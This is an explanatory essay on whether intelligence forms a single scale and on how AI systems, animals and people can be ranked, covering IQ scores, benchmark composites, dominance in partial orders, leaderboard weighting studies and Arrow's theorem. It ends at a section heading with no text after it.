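# Can Intelligence Be Measured? IQ Tests and the Ranking of Artificial Minds

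## The two claims and where they come from

Psychologists have ranked people by their scores on mental tests for more than a century. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now rank machines against people in a similar way, calling systems "human-level" or "smarter than humans", and some warn about what such systems might do. Critics, including philosophers and computer scientists, object that these descriptions have no clear meaning. In their view, intelligence is many abilities rather than one quantity, so minds cannot be ranked from less to more intelligent. A related argument is that IQ tests capture only part of human intelligence, so they cannot be used to measure machines.

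### Scores, benchmarks and profiles

An IQ score shows how a person's result on a set of mental tests, typically puzzles with words, numbers and shapes, compares with other people's results. Psychologists test a large sample of people and scale the results so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. Someone who scores 115 has done better than roughly 84 percent of the population that the sample represents.

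AI researchers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might contain several hundred programming problems and score a system by the share it solves. Most benchmarks cover one sort of task, so researchers run each system on many of them. The list of results, one for each task or ability, is the system's ability profile. Getting a single number requires combining these results into a composite score, for instance by taking a weighted average. IQ is also a composite score.

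The choice of weights can change which system ranks higher, even when the systems themselves stay the same. Suppose one system scores 90 in arithmetic and 40 in interpreting pictures, while another scores 60 and 70. With equal weights, both average 65. If arithmetic gets 70 percent of the weight, the first system leads by 75 to 63. If it gets 30 percent, the second leads by 67 to 55.

### The linear model

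Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system roughly as capable as a human across a broad range of cognitive tasks, though laboratories and lawmakers word the definition differently. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess, and may do it far better than any person.

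Many discussions rank narrow AI at the bottom, humans and AGI in the middle, and superintelligence at the top. This ranking assumes that all intelligent beings can be ordered, at least roughly, on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this assumption the "linear model" in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. The model doesn't cover how fast AI will improve, but forecasts of exponential growth in intelligence often rely on it, because a graph of such growth needs a single quantity on its vertical axis.

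Narrow AI is already a little hard to place on the scale. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, ranks below people in the linear model because it could only play chess. So the scale has to account for breadth as well as skill, and someone has to decide how much weight to give breadth.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel attribute the linear model to Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, with some justification. Bostrom describes a machine that first reaches a human baseline, then matches the combined intellect of humanity, then far exceeds it, which sounds like movement along a line. But his definition of superintelligence refers to multiple domains and does not require a single quantity, so an objection to the scale may not apply to the definition.

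Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of another philosopher, Susan Schneider, who doubts that AI will pass from narrow to human-level to superhuman. She points to what she calls savant systems, such as today's chatbots, which far exceed people at some tasks and fall well short at others. A system like that could become enormously capable without ever resembling a person.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel recognise that this observation does not by itself refute the linear model. A hiker who reaches a summit must pass the three-quarter mark somewhere, even if other hikers took a different path. Similarly, a machine's strengths and weaknesses might balance out at the human level overall, even if its profile looked nothing like a human one. Their own objection is more radical, since they argue that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

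### The argument from many abilities

Written out in steps, the first argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Intelligence consists of many abilities.
2. These abilities vary separately between minds, so a mind can be strong in one and weak in another.
3. No way of weighting the abilities against each other is privileged.
4. Therefore minds have no ranking by intelligence.
5. Therefore "smarter than humans" is undefined.

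Chilson and Schwitzgebel base their opening premise on a definition of intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are very many possible goals and environments, and the capacities they require seem to have little in common. For example, picking out objects in a cluttered room takes sophisticated processing, as engineers found when they tried to make computers do it, but there is no obvious reason to group it with solving verbal puzzles.

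The claim that abilities vary separately is empirical, and a matter of degree. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite animals that excel at the few things their way of life demands, and the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human intelligence is a collection of more specific capacities. They write that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations between abilities are weak, so one number would lose much less if those correlations turned out to be strong.

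They support the premise about weighting with a thought experiment. Someone lists every type of cognitive task, assigns each a weight, measures a system on all of them and combines the results, perhaps with a penalty for gross incompetence at anything important. This method, Model X, gives the system an intelligence of 3.56. There will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. Human abilities are not a safe basis for the weights either, because people would then be grading every other mind on what people happen to do well. Humans learn language easily, but they have a small working memory and are slow at arithmetic. Another kind of mind might draw up a quite different list of important tasks.

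The argument is weakest in the step from the premises to the first conclusion. If no weighting is privileged, then there are many possible rankings and none is official. It does not yet follow that there is no ranking at all, or that the rankings disagree about every pair of minds.

### A decade of objections

The argument took shape in replies to Bostrom. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed *Superintelligence* in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014). The first flaw Davis listed was the assumption that intelligence has a "well-defined, one-dimensional value", which Bostrom's equations for its growth require. Davis granted that some things connected with intelligence can be measured this way, such as processing speed and memory size, but argued that nobody knows how they relate to intelligence itself, and that there is no useful measure, or even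 definition, of intelligence across animal species. Davis treated the single value as an idealisation that makes Bostrom's case look stronger than it is, but did not call comparisons between minds meaningless.

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly lists five "heresies". The first denies that intelligence has only one dimension and concludes that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". Kelly likens the usual picture of intelligence to a ladder, or to loudness in decibels, and proposes instead a space of many dimensions in which animals and machines each excel in their own way. Kelly also predicts that no one machine will do everything people do better than people do it. This forecast about engineering is separate from the claim about meaning. It could turn out false, and anyone who knows what would make it false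 already attaches some sense to the idea of a machine that outdoes us.

Kelly's essay became a standard reference in debates about the dangers of AI. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of reasons people give for not worrying, include Kelly's point that intelligence has no metric or proper definition. They answer that a machine well above human level could be dangerous even if intelligence cannot increase without limit. This answers Kelly's doubts about endless growth but not the complaint about meaning, because Kelly thinks phrases like "above human level" are empty.

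In 2020 the philosopher Vincent Müller put the objection in mathematical terms in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. Müller wrote that Kurzweil and Bostrom "seem to assume" that the set of intelligent agents is "totally-ordered". In a total order, as with whole numbers, any two items either tie or one ranks above the other. Müller complained mainly that neither writer had examined this assumption at any length, and less that it was false. The section on superintelligence in Müller's 2026 revision of the entry no longer contains the sentence.

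Chilson and Schwitzgebel's paper of February 2026 is the fullest recent philosophical statement of the case. In an opposing article that appeared the same week, the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks, with two colleagues from machine learning and linguistics, argued that language models already have human-level intelligence. Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) invited readers to debate that conclusion. A commenter on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes a passage in which Chen, Danks and their colleagues urge readers to avoid "anthropocentric biases". Chilson and Schwitzgebel share that worry, but they conclude that the human level is a poor standard to begin with.

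People who try to define machine intelligence mathematically have faced this objection too. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) concedes that agents might not be totally ordered by intelligence, since each of two agents may be more intelligent than the other in some ways. It replies that the same is true of human beings, and psychologists study IQ scores anyway. That reply is reasonable only if IQ scores are sound and what makes them useful for people also applies to machines.

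### The argument from IQ tests

The second argument denies that it does carry over:

1. IQ tests sample only some of the abilities that make up intelligence.
2. Psychologists built the tests for people.
3. Therefore IQ tests cannot rank machines, either against each other or against people.

The argument draws its strength from language models, which, Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, can already score above the human average on such tests. In their view, this plainly does not establish that human-level AGI has arrived. Solving test puzzles may go along with a wider set of capacities in humans, but that would not show that it does so in AI systems.

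*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a slightly different argument. The theory behind IQ tests comes mainly from research on people, and nobody has shown that the correlations found in people would hold in a non-human intelligence. An AI system is therefore much more likely than a person to excel on the test but fail in real environments.

The argument depends more on the premise about whom the tests were made for than on the premise that they sample only some abilities. A doctor can learn about all of a patient's blood from a few millilitres, because the rest is much the same. An IQ test could likewise leave out most abilities and still be informative about people, provided that the abilities it samples tend to accompany the ones it omits. Psychologists found that link in people, and it may not hold for machines.

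People often make the two arguments together. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* reports a common version, that no one can give animals, people and machines an IQ each and rank them by it, and then disputes its importance. One might agree with the claim because IQ is the wrong measure, in which case a better test could still rank them, or because no single ranking exists, in which case no test could produce one.

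### Three strengths of the claim

"Intelligence is not one-dimensional" can mean at least three things. The weak version is that one number loses information. This is hard to deny, because the two imaginary systems had very different profiles but the same average of 65.

The middle version is that no single ranking is correct. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) gives a mathematical example. It compares artificial agents by a kind of election in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it. Any one electorate makes all the agents comparable, but a different electorate may reverse which of two agents counts as more intelligent.

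On the strong version, no two minds can be compared at all. *Extended Intelligence* (2022), which treats intelligence as a property of an agent in a context, illustrates the consequence with Otto, a man who relies on a notebook. If every change of context makes a new case, then Otto with the notebook in the morning and Otto with the notebook in the evening are different cases, and nobody can say which is more intelligent. Fixing a measure, such as how often Otto reaches his goal within some period, makes it possible to compare them relative to that measure.

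The weak version is a reason to publish the whole profile beside the composite score. The middle version is a reason to ask anyone who calls one system smarter than another which tasks and weights they have in mind. Only the strong version would make "smarter than humans" meaningless.

Kelly's headline states the strong version, but the essay's evidence, that there are many metrics for many types of cognition, supports the middle version at most. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mainly defend the middle version, though at one point they hope to avoid the temptation to judge which type of entity is "actually smarter". They also compare very different kinds of system when they allow that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

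## Whether one mind can be smarter than another without a single scale

The strong version of the claim, that no two minds can be compared, is false if even one mind is clearly smarter than another. Order theory, the mathematics of rankings, defines such a case exactly. The definition requires a list of tasks and a score on each, but no weights or overall total.

### Total and partial orders

A ranking starts from a relation such as "at least as good as". The relation is a partial order if it meets three conditions:

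- Every item is at least as good as itself.
- If x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- If x and y are each at least as good as the other, they are the same item.

A total order also requires that for any two items, at least one is at least as good as the other. Whole numbers ordered by size meet this condition. Ordering boxes by which fits inside which does not, because although a shoebox fits inside a packing crate, a long flat box and a cube may each be the wrong shape to fit inside the other.

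Ability profiles can be compared in the same way as the boxes. One system's profile is at least as good as another's if its score is at least as high on every task considered. The first system dominates the second if it also scores higher on at least one task. Two systems are incomparable if each scores higher than the other on some task. With only one task, two systems either tie or one scores higher, so incomparable pairs require at least two tasks.

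Here are three imaginary systems with their scores on three tasks:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 95 | 30 | 60 |

A beats B by 30 points on every task, so A dominates B. C is incomparable with both of them. It beats A on Task 1 but loses on the other two, and it beats B on Tasks 1 and 3 but loses on Task 2. "Incomparable" is a slightly misleading word, because the scores can still be compared task by task. C is 5 points better than A on one task and 50 points worse on another. But any overall ranking of C against A or B depends on how the tasks are weighted.

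If we add a fourth task on which A scores 20 and B scores 65, A no longer dominates B, even though neither system has changed and A still leads by 30 points on the other three tasks. Adding tasks can end dominance, but it can never create dominance between two incomparable systems, because each has already beaten the other on at least one task. Removing a task can create dominance, as C would dominate B without Task 2.

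Suppose two systems are evenly matched and their abilities on different tasks are unrelated, so that the winner of each task is like the toss of a coin. The chance that one of them wins all n tasks is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 1 in 4 for three tasks and 1 in 512 for ten. Dominance between close rivals is therefore rare unless the system that is better at one task tends to be better at the others. It becomes common when one system is so far ahead overall that the two systems' particular strengths and weaknesses rarely change which one wins a task.

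### Lining up the animals

On The Technium, Kelly challenges anyone who believes in a single dimension of intelligence to rank eight animals from least to most intelligent, among them a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus. He says there is no scientific evidence that intelligence falls along a single line, and that we have no single metric for determining whether the animals are all equally intelligent. Different animals excel at different things. He says a squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do.

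That figure of several thousand looks high. *Caching for where and what* (Delgado and Jacobs, 2017) reports that wild fox squirrels, given 16 nuts at a time to bury, put each kind in its own area when they fetched the nuts from one spot. This may make the nuts easier to remember. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that squirrels recall where they put their food, but 16 nuts is far fewer than several thousand.

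Chimpanzees are a better example of Kelly's point. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* compared four of them with five adult humans at touching four numerals on a screen in ascending order. It found that two of the chimpanzees responded in about 0.7 seconds whatever the numerals were, while people took about 1 second when all the numerals had one digit and 1.5 seconds when all had two. The people were new to the task, so the comparison was a little unfair. Still, on any list of abilities that includes this task, untrained people do not dominate chimpanzees.

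Many comparative psychologists, who study how minds differ between species, would decline Kelly's challenge too. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* recommends comparing specific, measurable capacities instead of intelligence. *In what sense are dogs special?* notes renewed interest in ranking species by intelligence but declines to rank dogs. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) point out that researchers call crows feathered apes but never ask whether apes are wingless crows. They complain that the old "ladder of nature", with humans at the top, survives in the field's talk of "higher" and "advanced" cognition.

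In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail argued that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence at all. He thought apparent differences came from test conditions, such as what an animal can see or how hungry it is. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021) introduces a collection of papers on this hypothesis. Nearly all the contributors agreed with Macphail that species do not differ in kind, but most thought they differ in degree, for example in how fast they solve a problem. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* goes further and finds robust differences in intelligence among birds.

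The usual position in the field is that some species outrank others but not every pair can be ranked, and the best data look a lot like this kind of partial order. *A Modular Mind?* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012) analysed results from 99 animals of seven primate species on 17 tasks. The tasks covered four areas: holding back an impulse, remembering where food is, tracking hidden food as cups change places, and choosing the cloth or string that has food attached. Spider monkeys did best with the cloths and strings, and orangutans did best at holding back, so those two species are incomparable. But chimpanzees and bonobos did better than long-tailed macaques in all four areas, which is dominance, at least when each area counts as one task.

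These results call for some caution, because the model left about two-thirds of the variation unexplained and different experimenters tested different species. Of the explained variation, half came from differences between species that held across all four areas and half from differences specific to one area. Other researchers have found something closer to a single scale. Amici and colleagues report that a comparison of 24 primate genera traced about 85 percent of the variation to a single factor, and that a comparison of 62 species traced more than 65 percent to a single factor. They suspect that the choice of tasks explains part of the disagreement, because the study of 24 genera included tool use, at which great apes excel, and almost nothing on impulse control.

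A single test makes it easy to rank animals on a single scale. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes a study of 567 animals from 36 species on two tests of impulse control, in which brain volume best predicted success. In one test, an animal has to reach around a transparent cylinder to get food instead of grabbing straight at it. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin, 2018) later reported that great tits passed this test 80 percent of the time, almost as often as crows and apes. A great tit's brain has a thousandth of the volume of a chimpanzee's, and few people would conclude from these scores that the two animals are about equally intelligent.

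Broader tests sometimes show something close to dominance. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* summarises a study in which two-and-a-half-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on physical problems and much better on social ones. On the same set of tests, however, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that macaques and baboons did largely as well as apes, which counts against ranking all apes above monkeys.

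Kelly is probably right that nobody can rank all eight animals by intelligence. But even without a full ranking, one animal in some pairs may still be smarter than the other.

### The centre fielder

Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Felten splits Kelly's heresy into the claim that intelligence has many dimensions and the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He has no firm view on the first, but says the second is "not correct" even if the first is true.

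Felten's example is playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, distinguishing balls from strikes, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at it than he is, because they all beat him at each of these skills. Nobody has to decide how much throwing matters compared with running to see this. In the same way, one entity could be more intelligent than another by being superior in every dimension.

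This seems to me decisive against the strong version, with one reservation about what it covers.

Felten's reply covers only lopsided pairs. If one major-league centre fielder is the faster runner and another is the stronger hitter, the two are incomparable, and the reply gives no way to choose between them.

### Machines larger than people

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a parody dated 1 April, makes a similar point about size. It offers seven proofs that no machine will ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning, because it could refer to height, volume, weight, or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. There are infinitely many possible metrics, and people who talk about supersized machines never choose one. The parody concludes that any future machine will surely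 be larger than us on some metrics and smaller on others, and a footnote concedes that lamp posts already exceed humans in narrow dimensions.

The paper does not name Kelly, but its joke counts against his inference. "Large" has many metrics and no official one, yet a container ship is still larger than a person. Having many metrics therefore cannot alone make "smarter than humans" meaningless.

The parody does not show that intelligence resembles size. The measures of size are roughly known, and geometry relates them, so an object that doubles in every length has eight times the volume. Even so, these measures can rank objects differently, since a weather balloon takes up more room than a person but weighs much less. Kelly compares intelligence to complexity instead. He doubts that anyone could determine whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747, because there is no good operational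 metric. If intelligence is more like complexity than size, there may be few clear cases of one mind being smarter than another, and only evidence about actual minds can settle that.

### Whether every mind must make trade-offs

Kelly argues that clear cases will never arise between machines and people. "You cannot optimize every dimension", he writes, and a mind that does everything cannot do each thing as well as a specialist. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class outdo us at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

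Trade-offs of this kind are real when resources are fixed, but two minds need not have the same resources. *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites* explains the Y-model, a simple biological model of this difference. An animal acquires an amount of resources a and divides it between two functions, with ab going to one and a(1 − b) to the other. An animal with 10 units that divides them evenly puts 5 into each. An animal with 30 units that divides them 30 to 70 puts in 9 and 21. Both face the same trade-off, but the second animal does better on both functions. Across a population, the trade-off shows up only if animals differ more in how they divide their resources than in how much they have.

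Animals often differ a lot in the resources they have. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* cites one meta-analysis in which studies often found little or no sign of the expected trade-offs, and another that found a positive genetic correlation between survival and other traits. Those results concern breeding and lifespan, but tests of animal cognition also tend to find positive correlations. Mice that do well at one kind of learning tend to do well at others, and most bird species tested so far show a similar pattern, according to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. Song sparrows are an exception. If every gain in one ability reduced another, and all the animals had equal resources, the correlations would tend to be negative.

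Kelly's point about specialists may well be true, but to dominate people, a general system only has to outdo people, who are not specialists in everything either. It can lose to a dedicated chess program and still beat every human at chess. It could also use the chess program for chess and a calculator for arithmetic, which would add their scores to its own profile but make it a bigger system.

Kelly needs a stronger premise, that human minds already make the best possible trade-offs, so any mind better than ours at one thing must be worse at another. He does ask why we couldn't be at the maximum of intelligence. But elsewhere in the essay he describes the human mind as one very specific type, in a corner of the space of possible minds, which evolved to keep our species alive on this planet. There is no obvious reason why a mind with that history, running on the energy a body can supply,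 couldn't be beaten in every ability.

### Whether abilities can be compared across contexts

*Extended Intelligence* objects to the comparison itself. If intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, including its tools, culture and surroundings, then the intelligences of agents in different contexts are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure.

The paper illustrates this with Fred, a master toolmaker of the Stone Age, and George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. Fred has spent years perfecting his hand axes. George makes far better tools with almost no effort and would easily beat Fred on a modern aptitude test. But George's skills would be of little use in Fred's world.

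Fred and George are an incomparable pair. Each might do better in his own world, so neither would dominate the other on a list of tasks that covered both worlds. But other pairs can be comparable, even though context affects everyone's performance. Someone who made better axes than Fred in the Stone Age and ran the factory better than George would dominate both men on that list.

*Extended Intelligence* leaves room for such a person. It allows that experimenters who hold the context fixed can compare agents on a task without any problem of incommensurability, and that one agent in its context can be better at a given task than another agent in a different one. Dominance requires only that a series of these comparisons all favor the same agent. The paper's argument does count against a general ranking that ignores context, so it supports the middle version.

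The paper also answers the suggestion that a machine might one day be better than the smartest human at every task humans now do. Such a machine would require technology that doesn't yet exist, and that technology would then be part of the context in which people live and work. Comparing the machine with people today would therefore be unfair.

One response is to compare the machine with people of its own time. But if those people may use the machine, they will never do worse than it does, however capable it is, since they can always copy its answer. So this comparison could never show that a machine is smarter. One of Garfinkel and colleagues' seven proofs is a version of this argument, that no machine could be larger than the same machine and a human together. An employer deciding whether to keep a member of staff would want to know what the machine does alone, and whether the person adds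 anything.

### Who chooses the list

A reader who commented on Felten's post raised a better objection, asking whether we understand the components of intelligence as well as we understand the component skills of a centre fielder. Dominance holds only relative to a list of tasks, and the result can depend on a single task, as the fourth one in the example above shows.

It is always possible to add a task that keeps one mind from dominating another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention that humans cannot detect electric fields in water, dodge softballs while hovering, or talk to dolphins by echolocation. With tasks like these on the list, people do not dominate bats or fish. If the list covers every environment that a computer could simulate, it is a theorem that no policy, or rule for choosing actions, dominates any other.

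Chilson and Schwitzgebel complain that any way of listing or weighting tasks is arbitrary. Dominance avoids half of this complaint because it uses no weights. Listing the same task ten times under different names also has no effect, though it would distort an average. But adding or omitting even one minor task can reverse the verdict.

The purpose of a comparison usually narrows the list of abilities that matter. Someone who asks whether a machine could replace an accountant wants to know about the tasks accountants do, so the ability to hover is irrelevant. People may disagree about whether some tasks belong on the list, such as calming an anxious client, but the claim that a machine is better than a particular accountant at everything on it can still be true or false. "Smarter than humans" is incomplete until the speaker says which tasks it covers.

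### People and machines in late 2026

Any broad list of abilities still includes some at which people outperform the best AI systems. In Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples, machines take in far more text than anyone could read, calculate faster and hold more in working memory. People are better at reliably making sense of everyday visual scenes and at delicate work with their hands. These examples date from February 2026, and people's lead in some of these areas may have narrowed since.

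Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as our architecture differs from that of machines. The difference in architecture is weak support for this forecast, because systems with different designs can match or exceed each other's performance. Felten expected machines to pass us gradually, in more and more dimensions. If so, there may be no single date on which they become smarter than us, though there could be a date on which we lose our last lead on a given list of abilities.

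Whether a system dominates also depends on whom it is compared with. To dominate one particular adult, it has to match that adult on every task, including the ones the adult does badly. Dominating everybody at once requires matching the best person in the world at each task, which no human does. A system could dominate a great many people individually long before it came close to dominating everybody at once.

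Dominance is a poor measure of how far away either event is. A pocket calculator is incomparable with a person because it is better at arithmetic and worse at nearly everything else. The best AI systems of 2026 are also incomparable with a person, although the gap between them and a calculator is enormous. Counting the tasks on which each side leads would separate the two cases, but a count weights every task equally, so it is already a composite score.

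## What happens when many abilities are combined into one score

A composite score would rank systems A, B and C, including the pairs that dominance leaves unranked. But it needs weights, and according to the argument from many abilities, no set of weights is better justified than any other. How much the rankings can differ from one set of weights to another depends on the systems.

### Three systems under different weights

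Here are the composite scores of A, B and C under three sets of weights:

| Weights on Tasks 1, 2 and 3 | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80 | 50 | 61.7 | A, C, B |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 88.5 | 58.5 | 90 | C, A, B |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 80 | 50 | 39.5 | A, B, C |

A is 30 points ahead of B in every row because it leads by 30 on each task, which makes its lead 30 in any weighted average. More generally, if one system scores at least as high as another on every task and higher on at least one, it gets the higher composite score under any positive weights. Three systems can be ranked in six orders, but no weights produce the three that put B above A.

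When two systems are incomparable, either can score higher if a task it wins gets nearly all the weight. So all positive weightings agree on which of two systems is better exactly when one dominates the other. Someone who refuses to choose weights is left with the partial order from the previous section.

Most people would accept some restriction on the weights, and even a loose one can settle much of the ranking. C beats A only if Task 1 gets more than two-thirds of the total weight, and B beats C only if Task 2 gets more than half. Anyone who thinks that all three tasks matter and that none deserves more than half the weight must therefore rank them A, C, B, even without choosing exact weights.

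### Model X and Model Y

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect every scoring Model X to have an equally plausible rival, Model Y. For incomparable systems, it is easy to find a Model Y that reverses their order. If one system dominates the other, Model Y can change their scores but can't reverse their order unless it sometimes lowers a system's total for doing better on a task. This is true of more than weighted averages. Suppose Model Y scores each system by its worst task, a harsh version of the penalty for gross incompetence that Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider. A then gets 70, B 40 and C 30, so B overtakes C but stays below A.

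Model Y may not be as plausible as Model X. To rank C above A, a model has to give Task 1 more than twice the combined weight of the other two tasks. If Task 1 were chess and the others were planning and understanding speech, hardly anyone would accept such a model as a measure of general intelligence. The claim that two models are equally plausible is much stronger for the first section's two systems, one better at arithmetic and the other at interpreting pictures. They tie under equal weights, so the slightest change in the weights puts one of them ahead, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one small change to another.

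Chilson and Schwitzgebel could fairly reply that a limit on any one task's weight means little until someone decides what counts as one task. If a test designer split Task 1 into 20 similar subtasks and gave every item equal weight, C would lead A by 90.5 to 88.6, even though no item would have more than a twentieth of the weight. Real collections of benchmarks have this problem. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models by their average on six benchmarks. Two of the six ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so the average in effect counted one result twice.

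### How often real rankings change

Sha and Zhao also tested how much that leaderboard depends on its weights. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks and ranked 4,576 models under each. The model that led under equal weights was only 441st on the mathematics benchmark. It lost first place in 38 percent of trials when every combination of weights was equally likely, and 23 models came first at least once in those trials. When the weights stayed close to equal, it lost first place in 12 percent.

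The same method applied to A, B and C would put C above A about 3 percent of the time and B above C about 18 percent of the time. The leaderboard is less stable partly because it has many models with close scores, many of them variants of one another, so small changes can reorder them. When Sha and Zhao dropped one benchmark, the leader fell to fourth, but nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten.

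Other studies find a similar mixture. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) ranks language models by how they adjust their way of speaking to a prompt. The same four models took the top four places under every scoring rule tried, but the order of the first three depended on the weights. In *ReLE*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) ranked 304 models on Chinese-language tasks with different weights for general, professional and reasoning use. A model's rank shifted by an average of up to 11.4 places between these schemes, compared with about 5 in traditional benchmarks. A shift of 11.4 places is under 4 percent of the table, but some models moved much further, and Fang and colleagues warn that a model ranked 8th overall may fall to 32nd for professional use.

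Some researchers avoid weights and report dominance instead. *PerfArena* (2026) compares the code that language models write on measures such as energy use and peak memory, which have no common unit. It counts only statistically significant differences. On one set of problems, GPT-6 Astra dominated 11 other models but did not differ significantly from Claude Opus 5.5 on any measure. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) uses people's preferences between pairs of answers and drops a model only if another scores higher on every objective. Three models remained when the objectives were coding, mathematics and following instructions. Dominance is easier to achieve on the few measures these studies use than it would be across all of cognition.

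### Using only the ranks

A weighted average assumes that points on different tasks are comparable. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, point out that gains may come more easily on one task than on another, and that a task with widely spread scores can dominate the average. Some tasks can therefore influence the result more than others even when all are weighted equally.

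One response is to ignore the scores and use only the order on each task. The three systems rank C, A, B on Task 1; A, B, C on Task 2; and A, C, B on Task 3. We could compare the systems in pairs, ranking one above another if it wins on more tasks. A beats B on all three tasks, A beats C on two of the three, and C beats B on two of the three, so the order is A, C, B. We could also use the Borda count, which gives points for each place. With three points for first, two for second and one for third, A gets 8, C gets 6 and B gets 4.

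Stretching or squeezing a task's scale doesn't change the result of either method. But both methods ignore the size of each win, so C's 5-point lead over A on Task 1 counts as much as A's 50-point lead on Task 2.

Majority comparisons have a more serious problem, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Take three new systems, P, Q and R:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | P | Q | R |
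| Task 2 | Q | R | P |
| Task 3 | R | P | Q |

P beats Q on Tasks 1 and 3, Q beats R on Tasks 1 and 2, and R beats P on Tasks 2 and 3. Each system loses to one of the others on most tasks, so these comparisons don't identify a best system. The Borda count gives all three systems 6 points.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues found a cycle like this in published results, using three measures of performance instead of three tasks (*Beyond Arrow*, 2026). On questions in formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. So GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. They found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects they searched. However, few people would count short answers as a form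 of intelligence, and cycles are less likely among measures that tend to agree.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the trouble is not confined to majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that combine several voters' rankings into one. With tasks as the voters and AI systems as the candidates, it says that if there are at least two tasks and three systems, no rule meets all five of these conditions:

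- **Unrestricted domain:** The rule works for every possible combination of rankings on the tasks.
- **Social ordering:** The result is always a ranking of all the systems, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** If one system beats another on every task, it ranks higher overall.
- **Non-dictatorship:** There is no single task whose winner, in every pair of systems, always ranks higher overall.
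- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** The overall order of two systems depends only on how each task ranks those two.

Majority comparisons fail the second condition because they can produce cycles. The Borda count fails the fifth because adding or removing a third system can change the order of the other two.

The theorem allows some minds with many abilities to be ranked, since its weak Pareto condition requires A to rank above B when A is better on every ability. Dominance meets every condition except social ordering, which it fails only because it leaves some pairs unranked. The theorem therefore doesn't support the strong version of the claim. It supports the middle version, because any rule that fills in the missing comparisons from ranks alone must violate another condition.

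One possible solution is to use more information than ranks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the economist Amartya Sen showed that numerical scores help only if they are comparable between voters. For tasks, this means deciding how many points on Task 1 make up for a point lost on Task 2, which brings back the problem of choosing weights.

If systems are graded "good", "acceptable" or "poor" on an odd number of tasks, ranking them by their median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. This requires each grade to mean the same thing on every task. If the thresholds can differ widely between tasks, an impossibility result similar to Arrow's applies.

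Another way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to drop its first condition. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to applying the theorem to moral criteria, arguing that a criterion, unlike a voter, can rank a given set of options only one way. A task also seems to allow only one ranking once every system has attempted it. However, the people who run a leaderboard usually choose their rule before they know how future systems will score, so they have some reason to want a rule that can handle unexpected scores.

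### Benchmarks as elections

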